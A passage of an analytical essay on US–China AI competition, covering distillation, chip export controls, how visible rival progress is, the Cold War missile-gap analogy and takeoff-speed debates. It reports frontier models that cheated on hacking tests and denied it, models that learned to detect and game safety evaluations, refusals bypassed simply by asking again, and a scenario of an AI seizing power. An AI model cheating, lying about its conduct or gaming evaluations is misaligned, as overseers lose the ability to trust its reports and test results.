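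Open release also helps Chinese companies learn from one another. When CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model in November 2025, it noted that more and more Chinese companies were working at the level of the country's best. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. If that contrast is accurate, American measures that cripple one Chinese company may do little to weaken China's position.

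Distillation is more direct. A follower that trains on the leader's answers avoids most of what the leader spent to discover what a good answer looks like. The News International reports that Anthropic intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The practice extends beyond these companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using the output of American models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

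People also carry knowledge with them, as Wang's point about Chinese-trained researchers at American laboratories suggests. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list returning researchers, espionage, smuggled chips and distillation among the ways China draws on American work.

Meanwhile, a given level of capability gets cheaper over time. AISI looked at hacking tasks that both Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, solved every time. At advertised prices, the average task cost $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek, a 45-fold difference. That gap overstates any efficiency advantage particular to Chinese developers. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, but its cost ranged from 53 percent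 less to 41 percent more. Most of the 45-fold saving probably comes from the five months between releases and DeepSeek's smaller profit margin.

A simple model shows why these channels can produce a steady lag. Suppose the leader advances by one unit of capability a month, the follower would advance by *h* units without any help, and copying closes a fraction *c* of the gap each month. The gap *G* then changes by 1 − *h* − *cG* a month and settles at (1 − *h*)/*c*. With *h* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the follower settles five months behind. It never overtakes the leader, because there is less to copy as it gets closer.

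Halving the speed of copying would eventually double the gap to ten months, but most of the change would take a year or two to appear. DeepSeek's researchers forecast that a gap of three to six months could grow to nine, which would mean losing between one third and two thirds of their copying speed. Nobody has measured *h* or *c*, but Chinese experts describe China as still copying a good deal. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China needs more breakthroughs of its own instead of improvements on existing approaches.

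### What slows them down

Followers need chips as well as ideas. Brookings, an American think tank, says in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that export controls and a shortage of capital constrain Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, by limiting their access to compute. Chinese chipmakers can't fill the gap for now. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told Egypt Independent that "they can't get the volume", because American restrictions also hamper Chinese chip production.

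Until recently, Chinese companies could get round the export controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. According to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), such chips were decisive for developing Kimi K3. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers of American chips to a data centre abroad have needed a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies more than the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

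A cluster of 750 H100 chips is small for training a large AI model. Epoch estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so 750 of them running at 40 percent of that speed would need more than seven months, and Kimi K3 is much bigger.

The effect on Chinese release dates may be large. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the interval between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and the new rule could push the model into 2027. These accounts come from anonymous insiders, and most of the delays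 they describe have not happened yet.

Chinese companies are already finding substitutes. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Moonshot switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy, and how it is trying to rent computing power in Europe. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. It also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times as large. A distillation ban works only if every company with a strong model enforces it, since a follower needs just one strong model to distill.

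### Is a short lead worth less?

A lead should be a smaller prize if followers catch up within months. If being ahead is worth the same amount every month and the discount factor is again 0.9 a year, a lead lasting *L* years is worth 1 − 0.9^*L* times as much as a permanent one. That is 6 percent for a seven-month lead and less than 8 percent for a nine-month lead. In the contest models of the previous section, spending rises in proportion to the prize, so rivals would put far less effort into winning such a short lead than into winning a permanent one.

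But a company can renew its lead by gaining a new advantage as the old one runs out. Every front-running model on Epoch's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, even though Chinese companies kept matching the earlier ones. A leader that always stays seven months ahead benefits every month, just as it would from a permanent lead. Fast followers mostly keep the leader from slowing down.

The claim that there is less to fear is more plausible, at least for the country behind. China has matched one American model after another, so Beijing has grounds to expect that it will match the next one too. But the same record hasn't reassured Washington. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent in the year to June 2026, when it fell to 6 percent. DW's *US-China AI rivalry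 heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported new threats from the Trump administration in July, and the rule on overseas data centres followed in November. American technology firms didn't slow their spending either, judging by the commitments that Graylin cites.

The events of 2026 give little support to the idea that a shrinking gap calms both sides. They are an imperfect test, though, because American officials believe China is catching up partly through theft, so some of their anger is about the method.

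### Problems with fast followers

A follower that releases its models openly gives their abilities to everyone else. AISI points out that once people have downloaded a model, they can often remove its safeguards, and the company can't monitor or withdraw it. The safeguards may be weak to begin with. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI gave it software flaws and asked it to build attacks that exploit them. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

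AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as the time defenders have to fix their systems before anyone can use today's strongest hacking abilities without safeguards. That gap was six to ten months and is now four to seven. So the short lag that reassures a rival government also gives a hospital with old software less time to fix it. Z.ai restricted the most sensitive hacking functions of GLM-5.3 to selected partners and verified users, which suggests that followers may become more careful as their models become more dangerous. The extra checks before public release took about two weeks, though.

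A short lag also leaves the leader less time for safety work. Amodei acknowledged that the American lead limits how far companies can slow down. A company that is three months ahead, for example, can't add six months of testing without falling behind. How much ground the leader would lose by slowing down depends on why the follower is close. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, and they divide Chinese capability into what is homegrown and what comes from the United States.

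The copying model shows why a follower's reliance on copying matters. With *h* = 0.5, the gap would gradually close if the leader halved its pace. If the follower could manage only *h* = 0.1 alone, and copied fast enough to be five months behind before the slowdown, it would still end up more than two months behind. A follower that relies mostly on copying slows down when the leader does. That is encouraging for people who want a slower race, but they would have to know which kind of follower China is, and tilmanr and Schaeffer's case rests on distillation being plausibly important, not on a measurement of its effect.

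The leader may also try to stop the copying. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) lists a White House memorandum, bills in both houses of Congress, and a scheme through which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate against distillation. It calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique, and many companies outside China use it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the Chinese campaign threatens national security by helping China overcome a large and growing shortage of compute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that illicitly train on American models' output, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*.

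The argument for balance has a serious problem, because followers have been catching up partly through rented American chips and answers from American models, and the United States can make both harder to get. A balance that depends on a rival's tolerance isn't very stable. Denying access may also backfire. In the model, it lowers *c* now, but it gives China a strong reason to build its own chips and methods, which would raise *h*. The United States could then have a larger lead for a few years but face a more independent competitor afterwards.

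### Matching models and matching power

A country whose AI models are as good as its rival's may still be less powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that states have overtaken others by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses in almost every industry, more widely through their economies. He argues that inventing the technology or dominating the industry that makes it mattered less.

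In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead of its rivals by spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan captured much of the world market for consumer electronics and memory chips, but it never overtook the United States, where computers spread through more of the economy.

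If Ding is right, neither gaining nor closing a lead of several months in the best model does much to change the long-run balance of power. That supports the claim that nobody needs to panic about each new release. It also means the two countries could have equally good models while one steadily pulled ahead in everything else.

China's government seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Its AI Plus programme aims to put AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. *Two Loops* (2026), from a US congressional commission, contrasts this approach with American laboratories' bet on compute and argues that China's open AI strategy reinforces its industrial dominance. China Daily reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used over 30 days in September and October on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models.

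However, use by software developers isn't the same as use across an economy. Ding has argued in other work that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese AI chips often run on different software systems, so developers spend extra time adapting their models to each one.

Spreading AI also takes compute, because answering each user's request uses chips. Distillation can help a company train a model, but the company still needs chips to run it for millions of people. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in 2026 because it had too little computing power. America's much larger share of the world's compute may therefore matter more for Ding's question than any gap in test scores.

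AI may spread faster than the technologies in Ding's historical cases did, since a company can start using a model without building a factory. His argument is also about economic growth over decades, so it doesn't rule out that a state could do something drastic with an advantage lasting only a few months.

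## Can rivals see each other's progress well enough to match it?

Rivals can usually see enough of each other's progress to copy it, but not enough to be sure that the other side isn't holding back something stronger. The argument for balance depends on progress being observable as well as gradual. A follower only has to know that a released model exists and roughly how it works to match it, but it is much harder for a government seeking reassurance to confirm that its rival has nothing stronger.

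### What shows from outside

Rival states learn the most about each other's progress from released models. American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on their own computers for as long as they like, while Chinese testers can only send questions to a closed American model, whose owner can cut them off. The United States therefore probably has a better view of Chinese models than China has of American ones.

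Published papers also help rivals see each other's progress, if people read them. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the release of DeepSeek's R1 as the moment that revealed how much of the competition had been happening out of view. But some of it had been visible, since DeepSeek had published a detailed technical report on the underlying model about a month earlier.

Data centres are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph them, power companies know how much electricity they use, and American technology firms tell investors how much they spend. Outsiders can use this information to estimate the largest training run a rival could have done. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts can run about 70,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling. Those chips could do about 2.2 × 10^26 operations in three months at 40 percent of their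 top speed, nearly 40 times Epoch's estimate of the computation used to train Kimi K2.5.

That figure is only an upper limit. The same chips may have been used during the three months to answer customers' questions, or to train dozens of small models instead of one large one. If researchers find a way to get the same result from half the computation, the building looks no different. Observing buildings in China also misses the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

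### What stays hidden

The leading laboratories now have stronger models than the ones they have released, so published comparisons cover only the models each side has chosen to release. Suppose an American company waits four months to release a model, as OpenAI did with o3, and a Chinese company waits two weeks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. A Chinese model released six months after its American equivalent is then nine and a half months behind.

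Friendly governments don't see everything either. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to Britain's AI Security Institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute.

New training methods are even harder to detect, because a few researchers can keep one in their heads. Military uses are also hard to observe, because a rival can try out a commercial model but can't see what an army has connected it to. In January, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that experts discussing the risks of AGI had listed limited transparency and the military use of AI among the factors complicating the rivalry.

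Outsiders find it particularly hard to tell how much AI is speeding up research inside a laboratory. If Amodei is right that this has been happening since the summer, they will see the effect only when the faster research produces something public. By then their information is out of date, and such a delay, like a follower's lag, matters more when progress is fast. A six-month-old estimate of a rival's capability is too low by a factor of 1.4 if capability doubles every year, and by a factor of eight if it doubles every two months. Late detection also makes restraint harder to sustain, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

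JPMorganChase argues that neither the governments nor the companies gain by disclosing their progress or constraints, so the state of the competition rarely becomes visible until some event exposes it. Some people in China call Anthropic's Mythos, which can find software flaws that experts had missed, a "reverse DeepSeek".

### Test scores as signals

Rivals can use test scores in place of inside knowledge, but the scores can be too high or too low. A score is too high if the developer trained on the test questions or if the model cheats. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that all five leading models it had checked for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A score is too low if the testers don't know how to get the best out of a model, or if the model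 refuses a task it could do. Some tests are too easy to separate strong models, such as the mathematics competitions in DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-5.5. Models can also recognise tests, so they may behave differently in a test than in use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models within a few months.

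Whoever publishes a score has an interest in how it looks. DeepSeek wants customers, and the tests it chose made V4 Pro look closer to the best American models than the US government's tests did. Private tests that developers have never seen are more trustworthy, but the testers need access to the model. A foreign government has no score for an unreleased model unless the owner chooses to announce one.

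### The case for a faster, more open advance

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND and Perry World House, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that this kind of uncertainty makes the approach to AGI dangerous, more than the power of the technology does. By AGI she means a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. She expects it in 15 to 30 years, with partial versions sooner, and calls the period before it arrives the "pre-AGI zone".

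Kreps starts from Jervis's security dilemma, in which states that can't read a rival's intentions assume the worst and may even strike now to avoid facing a stronger enemy later. She thinks AI makes this worse because rivals can't count progress the way they count missiles. It is hidden in datasets, private code and computing clusters, and it depends on companies whose aims differ from their governments'. She compares the pre-AGI zone with the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer such a period lasts, the more chances there are to misjudge the other side. A quick advance that rivals can watch could therefore be safer than a slow one they can't see clearly.

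She also expects AGI to calm crises. Governments could use it to simulate the economic damage from sanctions, for example, or to estimate how an adversary would interpret a blockade. She considers a single system under the United Nations implausible, so she proposes that countries and companies build their own systems and agree on common ways to test them and state their assumptions. If the forecasts roughly matched, diplomats could use them as a starting point.

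Kreps considers several objections. A state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage, and China might decide that secrecy gives it an edge in a crisis. She answers that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic misjudgement, and that they can open up in small, verifiable steps. Governments might also treat a shared system's output as neutral truth and so all make the same mistake. And models still hallucinate plausible falsehoods, which could compound through a chain of decisions until a crisis escalates. To address this last problem, she proposes testing the systems early and agreeing on what to do when they go wrong, much as air forces keep maintenance records. She also mentions a patchwork of secret "almost-AGIs" with unpredictable failures, but she attributes it to slow, fragmented development, so it supports her case more than it challenges it.

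The bigger difficulty is Kreps's explicit assumption of "a moderate level of transparency", enough for governments and competing companies to follow test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability, though not the details of how a model works. This assumption is in tension with her description of AI as hard to observe, and the facts of 2026 support only part of it. Outsiders can roughly estimate the scale of training, but test results are unreliable and don't include the strongest models until their owners allow it. Kreps suggests tracking compute, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use, which would improve estimates of scale but wouldn't reveal a better algorithm. She also counts on the Trump administration's support for open models, but the leading American models are still closed.

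Without transparency, faster progress makes things worse because what each side knows about the other goes out of date sooner. Slow progress should be fairly safe too if rivals can watch it happen. Most of the benefit she describes therefore comes from transparency, and speed adds much only if AGI does calm crises when it arrives.

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, argues in the same collection that speed is dangerous because it leads companies to cut corners. He points out that outside testing before a release now lasts days or weeks, while companies used to hold some models back for many months. But longer private testing also delays when rivals learn what a company has.

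If the chance of a disastrous misjudgement in the pre-AGI zone is 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent over 25 years and about 10 percent over five. Kreps's case for moving quickly rests mainly on this difference. But if rushing raises the yearly chance to 10 percent, the chance over five years is also about 40 percent. Nobody knows the real yearly chance at either pace.

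Kreps's reasoning is a problem for the argument for balance. Gradual progress keeps rivals' errors about each other small at any one time, because last year's information is still roughly right, but it also gives them more years to make errors. In her account, the ambiguity ends when AGI arrives. If there is no such threshold, as the argument for balance holds, the ambiguity would last unless the rivals became more open with each other. Even then, more information might not calm them, because in some models of a close race it leads both sides to take more risks.

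### The bomber and missile gaps

Twice in the 1950s, American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake them in weapons that could reach the United States. Bird and Bird recount both episodes from declassified documents in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) published their collection, which shows the CIA in a better light than the Air Force, but the later count of Soviet missiles supports the main points.

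In July 1955, American officers at an air show in Moscow counted 28 Bisons, a new Soviet long-range bomber. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. They estimated the factory's capacity from its floor space, which they knew from German wartime photographs, and assumed that it ran two shifts and that the Soviets would open a second factory. They also assumed that Moscow wanted enough bombers to hit every important American target, which by American calculations took about 500 bombers. In 1956 the official forecast was that the Soviets could have 500 within four or five years.

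CIA economists proved the Air Force's estimate of Soviet bomber production wrong by studying the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. In photographs taken near the factory, the numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The gaps showed that the factory was building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, so output was about half the estimate.

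By then the Soviets had tested an intercontinental missile and, in October 1957, launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts dropped the bomber forecast and predicted 500 Soviet missiles instead, with no solid evidence for the number. Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 their premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that mass production of the missiles had begun.

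The table compares the forecasts of Soviet launchers that American intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number that later analysis found. Its figures come from Bird and Bird's collection.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Most agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

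The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, made the highest forecasts. The Army and Navy made the lowest, which were closest to the truth, but other officials distrusted them partly because the two services competed with the Air Force for money. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, recalled in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he learned only later that the Air Force and the CIA had produced rival estimates.

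To settle the matter, the Americans had to show that there were no missiles in the places they hadn't looked. Their U-2 spy planes could photograph only parts of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months, partly because the Soviets protested. In May 1960 the Soviets shot one down on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and a summit in Paris collapsed soon afterwards. The first successful mission of the CORONA satellites, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights. The following spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September 1961 the official estimate of Soviet launchers had fallen to between 10 and 25. The United States was ahead, and probably had been since 1959.

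American intelligence also made the opposite mistake before it had satellites, missing nearly every important Soviet breakthrough, including the first intercontinental missile tests and Sputnik (David 2020). Analysts were late to see breakthroughs coming and then overestimated what would follow.

The false alarm contributed to an American build-up. After the Soviet successes of 1957, Washington started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for nuclear attack. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech in San Francisco, McNamara (1967) said that with more accurate information about planned Soviet forces, the United States would not have needed so large a nuclear arsenal. By September 1961 he knew that the Soviets had few missiles but not how many they would build, so the build-up continued and eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara was also defending his own record, and the Air Force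 would have lobbied for missiles in any case.

Officials watching AI would recognise his problem, because even an accurate picture of a rival's current models doesn't show what models the rival will have in two years. The bomber forecasts also show how easily analysts fill gaps in the evidence by assuming that a rival shares their own side's goals. An American official who assumes that Beijing is racing for superintelligence could read every new Chinese data centre as confirmation, although many may run ordinary AI for factories and hospitals.

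Fears of a missile gap ended because the early Soviet missiles were enormous and needed large launch sites near railway lines, which satellites could photograph. Satellites can find data centres too, but photographs can't show that a laboratory isn't hiding a stronger model.

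## Can a small lead become decisive when progress is smooth?

A small lead can become decisive if progress is fast enough. A country that always trails by seven months will be slightly behind while AI improves slowly and far behind while it improves quickly, even if neither side's systems ever make a sudden jump. The leader might still be unable to dominate its rival, and nuclear weapons make that much harder.

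### What seven months are worth

The leader's advantage is still 2^(*L*/*d*), where *L* is the lead in months and *d* is the doubling time in months. The table shows this advantage for three leads, including seven months, the average by which Chinese models trailed from 2023 to 2025.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
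| 7 months | 1.5 | 2.2 | 5 | 128 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |

The exponent *L*/*d* is the lead measured in doublings, and the leader's advantage changes only when this number does. The advantage grows if capability doubles faster while the follower stays the same number of months behind, and it shrinks if progress slows or the follower reduces the lag. The gap can therefore narrow in months while widening in capability. For example, if the lag fell from seven months to four while the doubling time fell from twelve months to three, the leader would go from 1.5 times the follower's capability to 2.5 times.

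Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, compares this to riders in the Tour de France, who spread out on a downhill stretch although the time between them stays the same. Its own concern is poor countries that adopt AI late. In its central scenario, the delay leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would have been without it.

Nobody knows how short the doubling time could get. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), reports estimates that Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth made for the research organisation Forethought. They estimate that software improvements have recently been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months, and that this could fall to one or two months once AI systems take over AI research.

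Suppose the leader automates its research seven months before the follower, and the doubling time of its software efficiency drops from six months to one. Over those seven months the leader's efficiency doubles seven times, while the follower's doubles little more than once. The leader's advantage grows from 2.2 times to 128 times, then stops growing when the follower automates too. If the doubling time dropped only to two months, the advantage would reach about 11 times. A 128-fold advantage would let the leader run roughly 128 times as many AI workers as the follower on the same number of chips. It would not give the leader 128 times the military power, and nobody has a good way to estimate how much it would give.

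The burst may also fade. Let *r* be the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software means more researchers, and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last, so progress keeps accelerating, while at *r* = 0.8 each takes 19 percent longer. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, which roughly means they expect *r* to be below 1.

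A small lead could become decisive without a discontinuity, because gradual progress can still be fast. Davidson's earlier forecast put about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with clearly superhuman systems within another year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only a little higher than the next but the slope is still dangerously steep.

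Leaks and imitation keep the leader's advantage from growing only if they speed up as much as research does. In the earlier copying model, the follower settled five months behind. If research on both sides becomes ten times faster and copying doesn't, the lag stays at five months, but the leader is ahead by ten times as many doublings. If copying also becomes ten times faster, the lag drops to half a month and the leader's advantage is no bigger than before. The size of that advantage therefore depends largely on whether AI helps spies and reverse engineers as much as it helps researchers.

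### The Industrial Revolution, only faster

The best-known argument that rivals will stay close comes from *Takeoff speeds*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of AGI is easier to build than AGI itself, so somebody will build one first. That system would already transform the economy and provide military capabilities almost as great as AGI's. By the time anyone has AGI, others should have something nearly as good. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, although he expected the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

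Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted a soft takeoff, which he described as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but argued that one project could still become able to take over the world. He borrowed Elo ratings from chess, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90 percent of the time. He estimated that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have had that advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. As an example, he imagined the Germany of 1939 transported back to 1910. In the 1850s, iron-hulled steamships made the world's best fleets obsolete within a decade.

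If a 30-year lead was decisive then, the equivalent lead would be three years if progress were 10 times faster, or about four months if it were 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that a project could get that far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. Every project can use the discoveries that others publish as well as its own unpublished ones, so the project with the most unpublished discoveries has the most to build on.

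Kokotajlo expected such hoarding to work because people and institutions would leak at about the same rate as today, however fast the technology moved. Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union built its bomb four years after the United States did. Investors had also shown that they would fund a laboratory through years of losses. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but he thought an entire economy would leak much more than a single company. He put the chance that some project would gain the ability to dominate at 30 percent or more, but did not predict that the project would use that ability.

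The historical step in Kokotajlo's argument is doubtful, as he partly admits, noting that he is no historian. Defeating every army of 1910 would be easier than governing the world afterwards. Real naval leads were also short. France's lead in ironclads, which Huntington described, lasted about five years.

Kokotajlo himself found a worse problem. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas that only the leader has and the time its rivals would need to find them. If a leader has 120 such ideas and its rivals find 40 a year, its lead is three years. When everyone works ten times faster, the same 120 ideas give it a lead of less than four months.

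To keep a three-year lead, then, the leader would need ten times as many secrets. If every project kept all its discoveries secret, the leader would get them. Similarly, two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart are still three seconds apart at full speed, although the distance between them has grown. But if the leader finds only 10 percent of its new ideas itself and takes the rest from public research, which its rivals can also use, its lead in ideas grows only slightly and its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

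In terms of the formula, *L* shrinks about as fast as *d*, so the leader ends up little more dominant than it started.

Kokotajlo still held that a project needs a shorter lead when progress is faster, and that leads of four months to three years are fairly common. He thought that if a single company did about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough to give it a decisive advantage. He also thought such an advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past, because leaks and spying would speed up less than the technology.

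His correction supports the argument for balance, but it depends on most progress being public. A laboratory that keeps its best models unreleased, and whose own AI systems do much of its research, gets less of its speed from public progress. Christiano's doubts were also mainly about companies, while the rivals here are major powers. In remarks that the review quotes, he agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated.

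The ratio of two rivals' overall capabilities might also miss the advantage that matters. Kaj Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, points out that an attacker only needs an offensive ability that beats the defences against it. Where attack is easier than defence, a small edge in one field could be enough. His example is an AI that is better at making plagues than people are at stopping them, and good enough at logistics to rebuild afterwards with factories it has bought legally.

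Sotala was writing about an AI seizing power for itself. A government would have less use for a plague, which could spread to its own population, than for hacking, which is easier to target. His other routes include faster hardware and a gradual handover in which AI systems do more and more of the economy's work. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) adds a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a catastrophe for human society but not to control it, so a leader that falls short of domination could still be dangerous.

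### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might be able to turn a small lead into a decisive one without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Davidson, examines whether the leader in AI could become so rich that other countries no longer mattered.

Economic growth has been roughly exponential in recent history, so two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. AGI could change this by letting countries turn output into labour. More output would buy more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, so the growth rate would rise as an economy expanded. Davidson illustrates this with the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the economy's initial size and *k* is a constant.

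Suppose two economies start at $30 trillion and $20 trillion, and *k* is set so that the larger grows by 3 percent a year at first and the smaller by 2 percent. The larger economy starts at 1.5 times the size of the smaller, and is six times its size after 30 years and about 50 times after 33. Shortly after that, the formula gives infinite output, so it can only describe growth for a limited period. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

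Trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest without trading with them. Davidson thinks a country could reach that share, because Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

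Davidson worries more about copying. Followers can take technologies apart and learn from them, and American companies would compete to sell AI abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would earn the most by directing them, and the new robots would be made abroad, in Germany for example. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of America and its allies that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian states.

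On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought this too cautious and argued that even a small nation with a head start of years, or maybe months, could outgrow the rest of the world unless others attacked or blockaded it.

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and describes the administration as laying the groundwork for American dominance. But the administration is pursuing that dominance partly by exporting technology, while outgrowing the world in Davidson's sense would require holding technology back.

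A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed the rest first could stay ahead even after its rivals matched its technology. Davidson isn't sure that a country with 60 percent of world output could claim much more than 60 percent of space.

Sytsma's RAND study turns the disagreement about copying into a condition. The model follows the gap between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, written Δ*x*, and in how widely they use it, written Δ*z*. Leaving out shortages of hardware, the gaps change each year by

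λ*x*·Δ*x* + β·Δ*z* for quality, and ρ·Δ*x* + λ*z*·Δ*z* for use.

The two λ terms are negative if gaps close by themselves, for example through imitation. β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how much improving the technology widens its use. Gaps grow without limit if βρ is greater than λ*x* times λ*z*. They also grow if λ*x* is positive, meaning that a lead in quality widens by itself, as it might with automated research.

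In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both λ terms are −0.2 and both β and ρ are 0.9. The product of β and ρ is 0.81, which exceeds the 0.04 product of the λ terms, so the leader pulls away even though its technology leaks quickly. When both λ terms are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, the products are 0.005 and 0.0625, and the follower catches up.

In the simulations, the leader starts 3 to 24 months ahead. Only about a fifth of the runs end in convergence, and in 39 to 62 percent of them, depending on the settings, the leader's income is at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares shouldn't be read as probabilities, because they depend on Sytsma's choice to draw λ*x* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5. With that range, 62 percent of the runs assume that a lead in quality reinforces itself, and those runs make up 96 percent of the ones that reach the hundredfold gap.

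If the follower's side restricts the leader's chips and scaling once the leader is five times as rich, it prevents the hundredfold gap in about two thirds of the cases without self-feeding quality, but in only 6 percent of the cases with it.

### What could the leader do to a nuclear power?

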